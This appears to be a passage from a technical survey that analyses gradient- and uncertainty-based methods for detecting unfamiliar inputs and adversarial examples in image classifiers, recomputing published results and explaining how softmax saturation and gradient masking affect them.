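Igoe and colleagues ask whether gradients have anything to do with GradNorm's success. Huang and colleagues had already shown that the score is a product of two terms:

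$$S_{\text{GradNorm}} = \|h\|_1 \sum_c \Big|p_c - \frac{1}{C}\Big|$$

An ordinary forward pass produces both the feature norm and the output term. On ImageNet, the feature norm alone had an AUROC of 0.747, the output term alone 0.817, and their product 0.863.

Igoe and colleagues then constructed a different score, ExGrad, which tries every class as the label and averages the norms, weighting each by the predicted probability. For the last layer it is

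$$S_{\text{ExGrad}} = \sum_c p_c\,\|\nabla_W \log p_c\|_1 = 2\,\|h\|_1 \sum_c p_c(1 - p_c)$$

The output term is zero for a fully confident prediction and highest for a uniform one, so a large ExGrad score is supposed to signal an unfamiliar input. But far from the data, the score vanishes along with the uncertainty. The following table compares the four scores in the toy network. All four use last-layer gradients and the sum of absolute values.

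| Score | Label | At (1, 2) | At (10, 20) | Large value means | Distant input looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberdiek and colleagues | Predicted class | 0.48 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
| Lee and AlRegib | All ones | 0.32 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | Unfamiliar | Familiar here, unfamiliar if a logit falls |
| GradNorm | Uniform | 1.52 | 29 | Familiar | Familiar |
| ExGrad | Each class, weighted | 0.84 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Unfamiliar | Familiar |

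To find out what the gradients contribute on real images, Igoe and colleagues took networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested each on the other two datasets, which makes six pairs. They compared seven gradient scores with the two output terms on their own. The means and standard deviations across the six pairs were:

| Score | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, all layers | 0.892 | 0.087 |
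| GradNorm, last layer | 0.906 | 0.092 |
| ExGrad, last layer | 0.925 | 0.047 |
| ExGrad, all layers | 0.926 | 0.053 |
| ExGrad's output term alone | 0.933 | 0.063 |
| GradNorm's output term alone | 0.935 | 0.064 |

The two scores that need no gradient came first, but the margins are small compared with the standard deviations. The standard deviations mostly reflect that some pairs are harder than others, so comparing the scores pair by pair is fairer. GradNorm's output term beat the last-layer version of GradNorm on every pair except CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where GradNorm reached 0.995 and the output term 0.948. Winning five of six pairs is weak evidence that the output term is better, especially since the pairs involve only three networks. It is stronger evidence that the gradient is unnecessary, because the plain maximum softmax probability also averaged 0.932.

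One of the seven gradient scores averages the gradients over the classes, again weighted by the predicted probabilities, before taking the norm. Each weighted gradient $p_c \nabla \log p_c$ equals $\nabla p_c$, and the probabilities add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. The score as written is therefore exactly zero for every input to every network. Igoe and colleagues nevertheless report a mean AUROC of 0.741 for its last-layer version, which is a reason to read such tables with caution. Either rounding errors differ systematically between datasets or the code computes something other than the formula.

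On ImageNet, the output terms alone were no longer enough:

| Output term | Alone (AUROC) | Times the feature norm (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.816 | 0.864 (GradNorm) |
| Negative energy | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| $1 - \sum_c p_c(1 - p_c)$ | 0.799 | 0.748 |

The feature norm helped in three of the four cases, and the best product wasn't a gradient. A different measure of feature size raised the energy product's AUROC to 0.917, but Igoe and colleagues chose that measure using the test data and say the comparison isn't quite fair. The energy product is also worse than GradNorm far from the data. If the largest logit rises with distance, both factors of the product grow, so the score grows with the square of the distance.

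ExGrad itself scored only 0.694. Igoe and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but their decomposition suggests one. Familiar images tend to have larger features and a smaller output term, so the two factors of ExGrad work against each other, whereas in GradNorm they work together. This doesn't explain the last row of the table, where the output term has the right sign but the product still does worse.

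They also tested Lee and AlRegib's idea that gradients reveal missing features. They added one training image from each class to the loss, on the theory that fitting all of these images together would require real features. If the idea were right, gradients from the whole network should detect unfamiliar images better than gradients from the last layer. Instead, the mean AUROC was 0.787 for the whole network and 0.925 for the last layer. The test is weaker than it looks, though, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the extra images only add a vector that does not depend on the test image. The layer comparisons by Huang and colleagues are better evidence for the same conclusion.

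The last-layer gradient is a function of p, y and h, which are all known before backpropagation starts, so it can't contain any new information. Gradients from earlier layers also depend on the features and weights in those layers, so they could be more informative than p and h, even if a simple norm over the whole network isn't a good way to use them.

### Gradient scores for pre-trained models

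Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, try to rescue the approach for cases in which someone has a finished model but no training data. Their score, REGrad, changes the weighting in ExGrad:

$$U_{\text{REGrad}} = \sum_c \sqrt{p_c}\;\|\nabla_\theta \log p_c\|_2^2$$

Using the square root of each class's probability gives unlikely classes more weight. For example, a class with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The method also gives later layers exponentially more weight and averages the gradients over several slightly noisy copies of the input.

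They support this with a proposition that the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is zero for familiar inputs, given enough training data and a sufficiently complex network. The last-layer formula contradicts this in general. The derivative of $p_c$ with respect to the constant added to its own logit is $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which is zero only if the network is certain. An ambiguous digit that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 has a nonzero gradient however many such digits are in the training set. The proposition can hold only when the labels have no noise, so it doesn't show that gradients separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

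The experiments are more favourable. The AUROCs below are averages over three runs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Entropy | ExGrad | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot characters | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.923 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.886 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.534 | 0.800 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 0.423 | 0.769 | 0.791 |

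The CIFAR-100 rows are the best evidence that something besides the network's output contributes to performance. Entropy is close to useless there, and GradNorm's output term is no better (0.504 and 0.417), yet ExGrad does reasonably well. Wang and Ji don't test an output term multiplied by the feature norm, so the improvement might come from the features rather than the gradient itself. But another of their results suggests that earlier layers help. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.882 with only the last layer and 0.907 with the earlier layers included.

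Their comparison with GradNorm reads its score backwards. They treat a large gradient norm as a sign of uncertainty, but in GradNorm it indicates that the input is familiar. They therefore report an AUROC of 0.107 for GradNorm on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which becomes 0.893 when the score is reversed. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the reversed value is also 0.893, higher than the 0.881 of their own method. Most of the large average improvement they report over GradNorm therefore comes from this sign error.

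The full method and entropy were practically tied at predicting which classifications are wrong. Wang and Ji measure this with a score that is higher when the more certain predictions are also more accurate, and it averaged 0.904 for the full method and 0.902 for entropy. The full method did better in active learning, which repeatedly adds labels for the examples the model is least certain about. Average accuracy there was 48.8% with the full method and 46.0% with entropy.

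Saturation also makes the REGrad score vanish, but more slowly, because the square root halves the exponential rate at which the losing classes' influence decays. In the toy network, the last-layer version rises from 2.2 at (1, 2) to 4.0 at (2, 4), then falls to 0.0008 at (10, 20). A detector based on this score might therefore flag moderately distant inputs but accept very distant ones.

### Using the direction of the gradient

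The norm of a gradient discards its direction, which two methods from 2023 try to use. *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) collects last-layer feature vectors from a small sample of training images, ten per class for ImageNet, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for nearly all of these vectors' squared length. It then projects a test image's last-layer gradient onto the space spanned by these directions and uses the norm of the projection as the score. A small score indicates an unfamiliar image.

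This score also splits into two factors. If P is the projection, the projected gradient is $(p - y)(Ph)^\top$, and its Euclidean norm is

$$\|p - y\|_2\,\|Ph\|_2$$

The relevant direction is that of the feature vector, which can be computed with only a forward pass. GradOrth replaces the feature norm with the norm of the part of the features that resembles the training data. This is a sensible improvement on GradNorm, but it is not evidence that gradients are needed.

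This approach doesn't solve the problem of distant inputs. ReLU features are never negative, so the most important direction in the training features can be chosen to have no negative entries. If any of the features that grow as an input moves farther away has a positive entry in that direction, the input's projection onto it grows too. With a uniform label, the score also grows, so the input looks familiar.

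On ordinary images, the results were strong. Behpour and colleagues compared GradOrth with detectors that modify the network's internals without using gradients. ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH removes most of the activations in a layer. For a network trained on ImageNet, with the same four unfamiliar collections as before, the averages were:

| Method | Uses gradients? | FPR95 | AUROC |
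|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| ExGrad | Yes | 47.4% | 0.751 |
| GradNorm | Yes | 40.3% | 0.873 |
| ReAct | No | 31.4% | 0.930 |
| ASH-B | No | 22.7% | 0.951 |
| GradOrth | Yes | 18.9% | 0.959 |

The GradOrth averages in the table are recalculated from the four individual results because the paper's printed averages (18.57% and 0.963) are slightly better than those results give. The ranking is the same either way. By 2023, the original gradient scores had fallen well behind detectors that don't use gradients, and GradOrth was slightly ahead of the best of those detectors in its own paper's comparison.

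In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) use the gradients of all layers. They backpropagate the energy instead of a loss, so they don't need to choose a label. Because a network has millions of weights, they reduce each gradient to a short list of numbers, either with principal component analysis or by comparing it with the average gradient of each class. They then apply existing detectors to this list as if it were a feature vector.

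In the last layer, the gradient of the energy is $-p\,h^\top$. Far from the data, $p$ approaches a one-hot vector, so this gradient grows with the features $h$ and doesn't vanish. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training gradients could therefore flag a distant input, provided that the reduction preserves the growing part. Detectors that feed the reduced gradients into a new softmax classifier saturate again.

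On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, ReAct had an average FPR95 of 23.0% when applied to the reduced gradients, compared with 30.7% when applied to ordinary features. But the advantage comes entirely from one of the four collections, a set of scenes called Places, for which the gradient version's FPR95 was exactly 0%. Without Places, the averages are 30.7% for gradients and 29.8% for features. Wu and colleagues interpret the 0% as a sign of a large difference in gradient space. The other three networks they tested had FPR95s of 35% or more on the same images, so the result probably reflects some peculiarity of that one set-up.

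The results for the other three networks, including a vision transformer, are more convincing. For each of them, the best gradient version had an FPR95 between 5 and 7 points lower than the best feature version. The comparison still isn't entirely even, because the best gradient versions include an extra classifier trained on 50,000 labelled images, while the feature versions use the network as it is. On CIFAR-10 the gains were mostly small. With a ResNet-18, for example, the best gradient version had an FPR95 of 21.6%, compared with 21.7% for the best other method.

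In transformers, the normalisation before the output layer keeps the Euclidean length of h nearly constant, apart from a learned rescaling. The feature norm therefore carries little information, and a last-layer gradient norm reduces to roughly its output term.

### ODIN and the input gradient

ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2017, uses the gradient with respect to the input instead of the weights. Huang and colleagues name it as their inspiration. It moves each input slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class k, then uses the maximum softmax probability of the altered input as the score. In the notation used here, the step is

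$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_k(x)\big)$$

This step, the fast gradient sign method in reverse, tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate.

Because only the sign of the gradient matters, a tiny gradient produces the same step as a large one, unless rounding turns it into zero. The maximum softmax probability is still a problem, because it can't distinguish between two saturated predictions. ODIN therefore also divides the logits by a large temperature T. For large T, the softmax is approximately linear:

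$$p_k \approx \frac{1}{C} + \frac{f_k - \bar f}{C\,T}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average logit. The score then measures the lead of the winning logit over the average. With two classes and T = 1, logit gaps of 20 and 40 both give a probability of 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. With T = 1,000, the probabilities are 0.505 and 0.510. The difference looks small, but a detector only needs the order of the scores.

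But a high temperature only postpones saturation. In the earlier example with logits 2x and 0, T = 1,000 moves the point where the computed probability reaches exactly 1 from about x = 8.3 to about x = 8,300. The winning logit's lead also grows with distance, so distant inputs still get the highest scores. The small step doesn't prevent this, because within one linear region it raises the lead by nearly the same amount wherever the input is.

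For ordinary images, ODIN clearly improves on the maximum softmax probability in some settings and makes little difference in others. Behpour and colleagues found that it cut the average FPR95 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 24.6%. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues measured a smaller reduction, from 77.0% to 73.0%. Lee and AlRegib found no gain for a network trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 0.815 with or without ODIN.

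## Detecting adversarial examples with uncertainty and gradients

An adversarial image may look exactly like a natural one to a person, so a detector needs some other sign that something is wrong. Model uncertainty may provide one. Smith and Gal hypothesize that attacks push images off the manifold, the thin surface that natural images occupy. If so, the images end up where training does little to constrain a network's predictions, and a good model should be uncertain about them.

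Uncertainty is meant to be an easily computed substitute for measuring the distance to the surface directly. Smith and Gal note that distance in pixel values is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike, and that models of the density of natural images are hard to scale up.

The hypothesis may not hold for every attack. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, point out that an attacker who keeps the change as small as possible can stay near the surface. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, describe another difficult case, in which the image is close to real examples of the wrong class but far from the decision boundary. The network is then likely to be confident, and the image does not obviously differ from real data.

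### Flat areas next to real images

The theorems about distant inputs don't apply directly to adversarial examples, which are close to real images. But saturation requires only a large gap between logits, and many attacks create one.

Suppose an attacker raises the loss $-\log p_y$ for the correct class y. Using the earlier formula for the input gradient, the gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y) = \sum_c p_c\,(v_c - v_y)$$

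where $v_c$ is the input gradient of logit c. Once the network assigns nearly all the probability to a wrong class k, this becomes $v_k - v_y$, which generally isn't zero. The attacker can keep increasing the lead of the wrong class, even though the gradients of the probabilities and uncertainty scores are vanishing.

As a rough example, suppose an image has 3,072 values and the entries of $v_k - v_y$ average 0.05 in absolute value. Within a linear region, changing every value by one brightness level out of 255 in the most damaging direction adds about 0.6 to the gap. Ten such steps past the decision boundary add 6, which gives a two-class network 99.8% confidence in the wrong answer.

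Averaging over dropout passes doesn't prevent this. Suppose that the wrong class leads by m + 2 in half of the passes and by m − 2 in the other half, where m is the average lead:

| Position of the image | Average lead m | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 | 0.229 | 0.038 |
| Just past the boundary | 1 | 0.668 | 0.282 |
| Further past it | 4 | 0.229 | 0.038 |
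| Well past it | 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0001 |

A detector would do well against an attack that stops just past the boundary, but worse as the lead grows. At a lead of 4, the attacked image has exactly the same scores as the original, and at 10 it looks safer than the original. In a real network, the passes may spread further apart as the lead grows, which would slow the decline in detection.

### Early detectors based on dropout

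Li and Gal mainly wanted to improve the training of dropout networks. The usual procedure tends to underestimate uncertainty because it fits only one part of the range of plausible weights. They changed the training loss to cover more of that range and used adversarial images as one test of the new loss.

Li and Gal tested networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST digits, averaging predictions over ten dropout passes. As the step size of the fast gradient sign method grew, the predictive entropy of the dropout networks rose, while an ordinary network stayed confident in its wrong answers. They show this in plots but give no AUROC, so it's hard to tell how well an entropy threshold would have detected the adversarial examples.

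Li and Gal also moved digits towards the class "0" in up to 40 small steps. By the time a dropout network was confident in that class, the images also looked like zeros to a person. This is good behaviour for a classifier, but it is little evidence about detection, because an image that has become a zero is no longer an adversarial example. Li and Gal did not design the attacks to keep the uncertainty low, and they call their results initial.

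Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, also found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about adversarial images but behaved similarly on images with random Gaussian noise. A detector based on uncertainty alone might therefore flag images from a noisy camera as adversarial.

Feinman and colleagues made their test harder for this reason. Their detector had to separate adversarial images from both clean images and noisy ones with changes of a similar size. It used two measurements:

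- the variance of the predicted probabilities over 50 dropout passes
- the density of training images of the predicted class around the test image, measured in the features of the last hidden layer

A logistic regression combined the uncertainty and gradient measures. It was trained on adversarial images from the same attacks, and its AUROC over all attacks was 0.926 for MNIST, 0.855 for CIFAR-10 and 0.902 for SVHN.

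The attacks included two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. BIM-A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps. JSMA changes a small number of pixels, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a minimal change. For CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack | Images with higher uncertainty than the original | Images with lower density than the original | AUROC of the combined detector |
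|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.722 |
| BIM-A | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.811 |
| BIM-B | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.954 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.915 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.922 |

The BIM results look very much like the effect of saturation. BIM-A, which stops at the decision boundary, raised the uncertainty of most images, while BIM-B, which continues past it, lowered the uncertainty of nearly all of them. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where 99.2% of BIM-A images and 60.7% of BIM-B images gained uncertainty.

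The combined detector still caught BIM-B, probably thanks to the density measurement. Density depends on the features rather than on the softmax output, so it can keep falling after the probabilities have stopped changing. It flattens out too, once the features are far from all training examples, but it does so at zero, which signals an unfamiliar input. (The logistic regression may also have learned that unusually low uncertainty is suspicious.)

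### Attacked images and ambiguous images

Smith and Gal prefer mutual information to entropy because an entropy detector would flag an unaltered but ambiguous digit, such as one halfway between a 1 and a 7, whereas the digit's mutual information should stay low.

They tested this by blending pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. The first averaged the pixels, producing two faint overlapping digits, which don't occur in the data. The second used a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each image into a few numbers (a point in its latent space) and reconstructs an image from them. Averaging these numbers for two digits and decoding the result gives a plausible in-between digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked clearly only for the pixel averages. The same difference appeared at the halfway point over 3,000 random pairs.

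This is good evidence that mutual information can separate ambiguous images from unnatural ones. It is weaker evidence that mutual information can detect attacks, because nobody optimised the blends to make the network confident. Smith and Gal point out that attacks usually do raise confidence. High confidence means low predictive entropy, which mutual information can't exceed, so a confident attack gets a low detection score. For two classes, an average confidence of 99.9% limits the mutual information to 0.008 nats, out of a possible 0.693.

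The same reasoning covers the class variance that Feinman and colleagues used. Smith and Gal replace log p with the first term of its expansion around p = 1, which is p − 1. The mutual information then becomes

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p^{(k)}) \;\approx\; \sum_c\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big(p_c^{(k)}\big)^2 - \bar p_c^{\,2}\Big) = C\,\bar\sigma^2$$

for K passes and C classes, where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the class variance. The approximation is crude for small probabilities, since log 0.01 is −4.6 but 0.01 − 1 is only −0.99. But both scores rise when the passes disagree, which explains why a rather ad hoc variance had worked as a detector.

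### Holes in the uncertainty

Smith and Gal then used an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space to map the uncertainty of a dropout network trained on MNIST. They decoded each point in the latent space into an image, gave that image to the network, and coloured the point by the network's uncertainty.

Close to the training digits, the map looked as hoped. Entropy was high in the gaps between classes, but mutual information was low because the images there resembled digits. Further out, the map had holes where the network was confident even though the decoded images were essentially nonsense. For example, the network confidently classified one meaningless shape as a 2.

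They attribute the holes to the dropout approximation, which samples variations around one solution rather than the full range of plausible weights. If all the sampled networks extrapolate in the same way, they give the same meaningless prediction. The members of an ensemble similarly agree on inputs far from their training data, although the images here have ordinary pixel values.

Smith and Gal propose using an ensemble of dropout networks with different random starting weights, hoping that each will settle on a different solution. Pooling the passes from all the networks into one sample filled some of the holes, even with a small ensemble. They judge this by eye, without a detection score, and caution that training is not guaranteed to find all the plausible solutions in the right proportions.

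The map also has a limit that the paper doesn't discuss. It shows only images that the decoder can produce, and those form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. An adversarial change to a real digit will almost always leave that surface. The holes therefore prove that the network can be confident about meaningless images, but the map can't show whether similar holes lie right next to real digits, where an attacker would need them.

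### Cats and dogs

Defences that work on MNIST often fail on more realistic images, so Smith and Gal also tested on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and averaged the outputs of 20 passes. Only the retrained part used dropout, so all 20 passes shared the same convolutional features.

The detector had to separate adversarial photographs from clean and noisy ones. The attacks were BIM, a single-step fast gradient attack, and the momentum iterative method, which had recently won an adversarial attack competition. The size ε of an attack is the largest change it makes to any pixel value.

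| Attack | ε | Entropy, single network (AUROC) | Entropy, dropout (AUROC) | Mutual information, dropout (AUROC) | Attacks on the dropout network that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% |
| BIM | 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 91.7% |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% |
| Momentum iterative | 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 90.7% |
| Fast gradient | 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% |
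| Fast gradient | 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 54.7% |

Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information gives a useful AUROC, which is true if high uncertainty has to indicate an attack. But an AUROC of 0.05 for entropy means that the adversarial photographs nearly always had lower entropy than the others. Reversing the score, so that low entropy indicates an attack, would give AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 against the two iterative attacks, far better than mutual information.

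A reversed score wouldn't make a sensible detector in general, because it would flag the easiest real photographs and probably miss attacks that stop near the decision boundary. The result does show how much the iterative attacks raised the network's confidence. The adversarial photographs had less entropy than the real ones but more mutual information, which suggests that the typical real photograph had high entropy and very little mutual information. Smith and Gal suspect that the dataset contains many photographs that are ambiguous to the network.

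Mutual information was close to useless for detecting the fast gradient attack. Smith and Gal suspect this is connected to the attack's low success rate, but removing the failed attacks lowered the AUROC to 0.497 for ε = 5 and 0.491 for ε = 10.

In this experiment, attacks succeeded more often with dropout than without it in all six comparisons, contrary to their claim that dropout networks are harder to attack. For example, BIM at ε = 5 changed the label in 90.0% of cases with dropout and in 75.7% without it. One reason may be that averaging over dropout passes made this network less accurate even on clean photographs.

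The attackers in this test had full access to the network, but they tried only to change the prediction, not to keep the mutual information low.

### Weight gradients as features

*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) detects misclassified images, adversarial or not, from the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the predicted class as the label. As the earlier formula for the last layer shows, that gradient vanishes when the network is confident, so the detector should fail to detect an attack strong enough to make the network confident.

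They get around this with a small change to the procedure:

1. Run the network on the image x and record the predicted class y.
2. Blur the image slightly and run the network again on the blurred version.
3. Compute the loss of the second output with y as the label, and take the gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Add up the absolute values of the gradient in each layer, and give these sums to a logistic regression.

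Suppose an attack gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9999. Without blurring, the output factor of the last-layer gradient is 2(1 − 0.9999), or 0.0002. If the blur destroys the attack and the probability of that class drops to 0.01, the factor rises to 1.98. Saturation then no longer hides the attack. Lust and Condurache report that blurring improves the results but isn't essential.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
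|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| BIM-A | 0.985 | 0.847 | 0.919 |
| BIM-B | 0.992 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| JSMA | 0.958 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

These AUROCs are high, and for CIFAR-10 the method needed only 35 parameters and 0.5% of the computing time of a nearest-neighbour detector. Its AUROC for detecting the same network's ordinary mistakes was 0.893.

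However, Lust and Condurache trained a separate logistic regression for each attack, on 80% of the images they had generated with it. The detector for one attack can therefore learn to flag large gradients, while the detector for another learns to flag small ones. In practice, nobody knows which attack to expect. Lust and Condurache also didn't test the detectors against an attacker who knew about them.

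In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) show that the rule can reverse. They trained a ReLU network on two classes from CIFAR-10 and compared the gradient norm of each attacked image with that of its original. The norm was larger for 93% of BIM-A images but for only 2% of BIM-B images. They attribute this to the loss being much more sensitive to the weights when an image is near the decision boundary than when it is beyond it. The norm was larger for 21% of images from the fast gradient sign method. That method's single step was on average about four times as long as the total change made by BIM-A, so it may have overshot the boundary too.

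They therefore used the direction of the gradient. Their detector computes the cosine similarity between the test image's gradient and the gradients of a fixed set of training images. For the last layer, where the gradient is $(p - y)h^\top$, the cosine similarity of two gradients is the product of two simpler ones:

$$\cos(p - y,\; p' - y')\cdot\cos(h, h')$$

Here p, y and h are the probabilities, label and features of one image, and primes denote those of the other. The length of p − y cancels, so the measurement remains informative until rounding makes the gradient exactly zero.

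A logistic regression trained on these similarities had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for six attacks on each of the two image datasets, and 1.00 for four attacks on an Android malware classifier. When Dhaliwal and Shintre left one attack out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy mostly stayed above 93%, but it fell to 78% for BIM-B on MNIST.

*Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) applies the method from Lee and AlRegib's earlier work to adversarial images. The method uses an all-ones label and a small second network. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was between 0.896 and 0.985 across six attacks. Detection using the maximum softmax probability was close to guessing, with an AUROC between 0.497 and 0.604.

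With the all-ones label, a confident prediction doesn't make the gradient vanish as long as the logits of the other classes are low, and the last-layer score then mostly measures the size of the features. Lee and colleagues found that gradient norms separated clean and attacked images more clearly than activation norms did, which suggests that the gradient adds something. They compared only norms, though, and other functions of the activations may do better than the gradient. A detector based on distances between feature vectors reached 0.9995 or more against BIM and the fast gradient sign method, while theirs reached 0.935 to 0.969.

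Their small network was also trained on attacked images made by the same methods as those in the test set. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so these results don't cover an attacker who knew of the detector.

### Attackers who know of the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that detectors of this period, including the dropout detector, failed against attackers who knew about them. Smith and Gal describe the dropout detector as a partial exception, but add that attacks on dropout networks can succeed with changes too small to see.

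Detection can fail when the attacker knows about the detector. Dhaliwal and Shintre tested informed attackers against a version of their detector that uses thresholds on the gradient's norm and on its highest similarity to a training gradient. The AUROC was 0.87 to 0.96 on MNIST, but only 0.50 to 0.59 on photographs from the two CIFAR-10 classes, which is little better than chance.

*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) describes a detector that rejects an image if the norm of the network's input gradient exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, with 6% of clean images rejected, the results were:

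| Attack | Share detected | Median size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 0.36 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.34 |
| Carlini–Wagner, designed to avoid detection | 22% | 0.81 |

All these attacks changed an image until the network misclassified it. Stopping there leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where the gradients of the softmax probabilities tend to be largest, so near-perfect detection of the first three attacks is expected. The detector forced the informed attacker to make a change more than twice as large, which is a real benefit, but a person might still not notice the larger change.

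Better Bayesian inference doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) attacked Bayesian networks with fairly simple methods and also tested detection by predictive uncertainty. The networks were highly vulnerable, even those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that researchers often treat as the reference for accurate inference. Feng and colleagues also trace several earlier claims of robustness to conceptual and experimental errors. These findings weaken Smith and Gal's hope that handling uncertainty properly would make networks hard to fool as a side effect.

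### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Published results for recent detectors are still excellent against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of a set of weight gradients, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Its reported detection rates on CIFAR-10 are above 92%, including against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

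The method defines the gradient with the true label, which a deployed detector doesn't have. With it, the output factor of the last-layer gradient is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction and close to 2 for a confident wrong one. But anyone who knew the true label could compare it with the prediction instead. The definition makes more sense in one of the experiments, where several parties train a shared model on their own labelled data and a server checks for parties that send adversarial examples.

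Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, look for inconsistencies between a network's layers and fit their detector on clean data alone. They first compared clean images with altered versions. The difference between the two images grew unusually fast from one layer to the next in 87.5% of pairs with an adversarial image, but in only 3.6% of pairs with a harmless alteration. In use, a detector doesn't have the clean original, so theirs checks whether a small model can reconstruct the earlier layers' features from those of the last layer.

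Another part of their detector measures how unstable the prediction is under slight transformations of the image and multiplies that instability by the prediction's entropy. A saturated attack drives the entropy towards zero, which lowers this part of the score when it should rise. The combined score may compensate because it compares each part with clean data and squares the result, so an unusually low value can also trigger detection. Yun and colleagues report strong results against standard attacks and test informed attackers separately.

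Testing detectors against attacks designed to evade them has become more common. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, includes attacks that aim to fool the classifier and evade the detector together, because such attacks often defeat detectors that had looked reliable. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on projected gradient descent attacks and tests it on four other attacks without retraining, a check that many older evaluations lacked. It also tests the detector on attacks designed with the detector in mind.

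The high AUROCs in this field therefore support only the claim that uncertainty and gradients can detect attacks by people who don't know about the detector, which doesn't justify relying on it against better-informed attackers. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that detection can be as difficult as classifying the attacked images correctly if the attacker knows everything about the system. It recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the changes to the images stay within the permitted size, and reporting how often the attacks succeed, because an attack can also fail for lack of usable gradients (gradient masking), which would make a weak detector look strong.

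## When vanishing gradients make a network look robust

Researchers usually test a network's robustness by searching for adversarial examples the way an attacker would, by following the input gradient of the loss. They then report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. If the gradient is close to zero, the search finds nothing and the network appears safe, even if a small change to the image would fool it, a problem called gradient masking.

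### A flat loss and a distant boundary

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of p and a lead of z over the other logit. The search tries to raise the loss $L = -\log p$. With two classes, the formula for its gradient from the previous section becomes

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p)\,\nabla_x z$$

At 90% confidence the factor is 0.1, and at 99.9999% it is one millionth. The gradient is therefore smallest for the images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, which are the images a robustness test perturbs to cause misclassification.

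Within one linear region, the distance to the decision boundary is $z/\|\nabla_x z\|$, the length of the shortest input change that brings z to zero. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this distance unchanged but pushes 1 − p toward zero. The table shows three networks with a single feature x and a lead of z = kx, so the boundary is always at x = 0.

| k | Input x | Lead z | 1 − p | Size of loss gradient | Distance to boundary |
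|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁴ | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.0012 | 200 |

The first two networks predict the same class at every input and are equally easy to fool. Only the third has a small gradient because its boundary really is far away.

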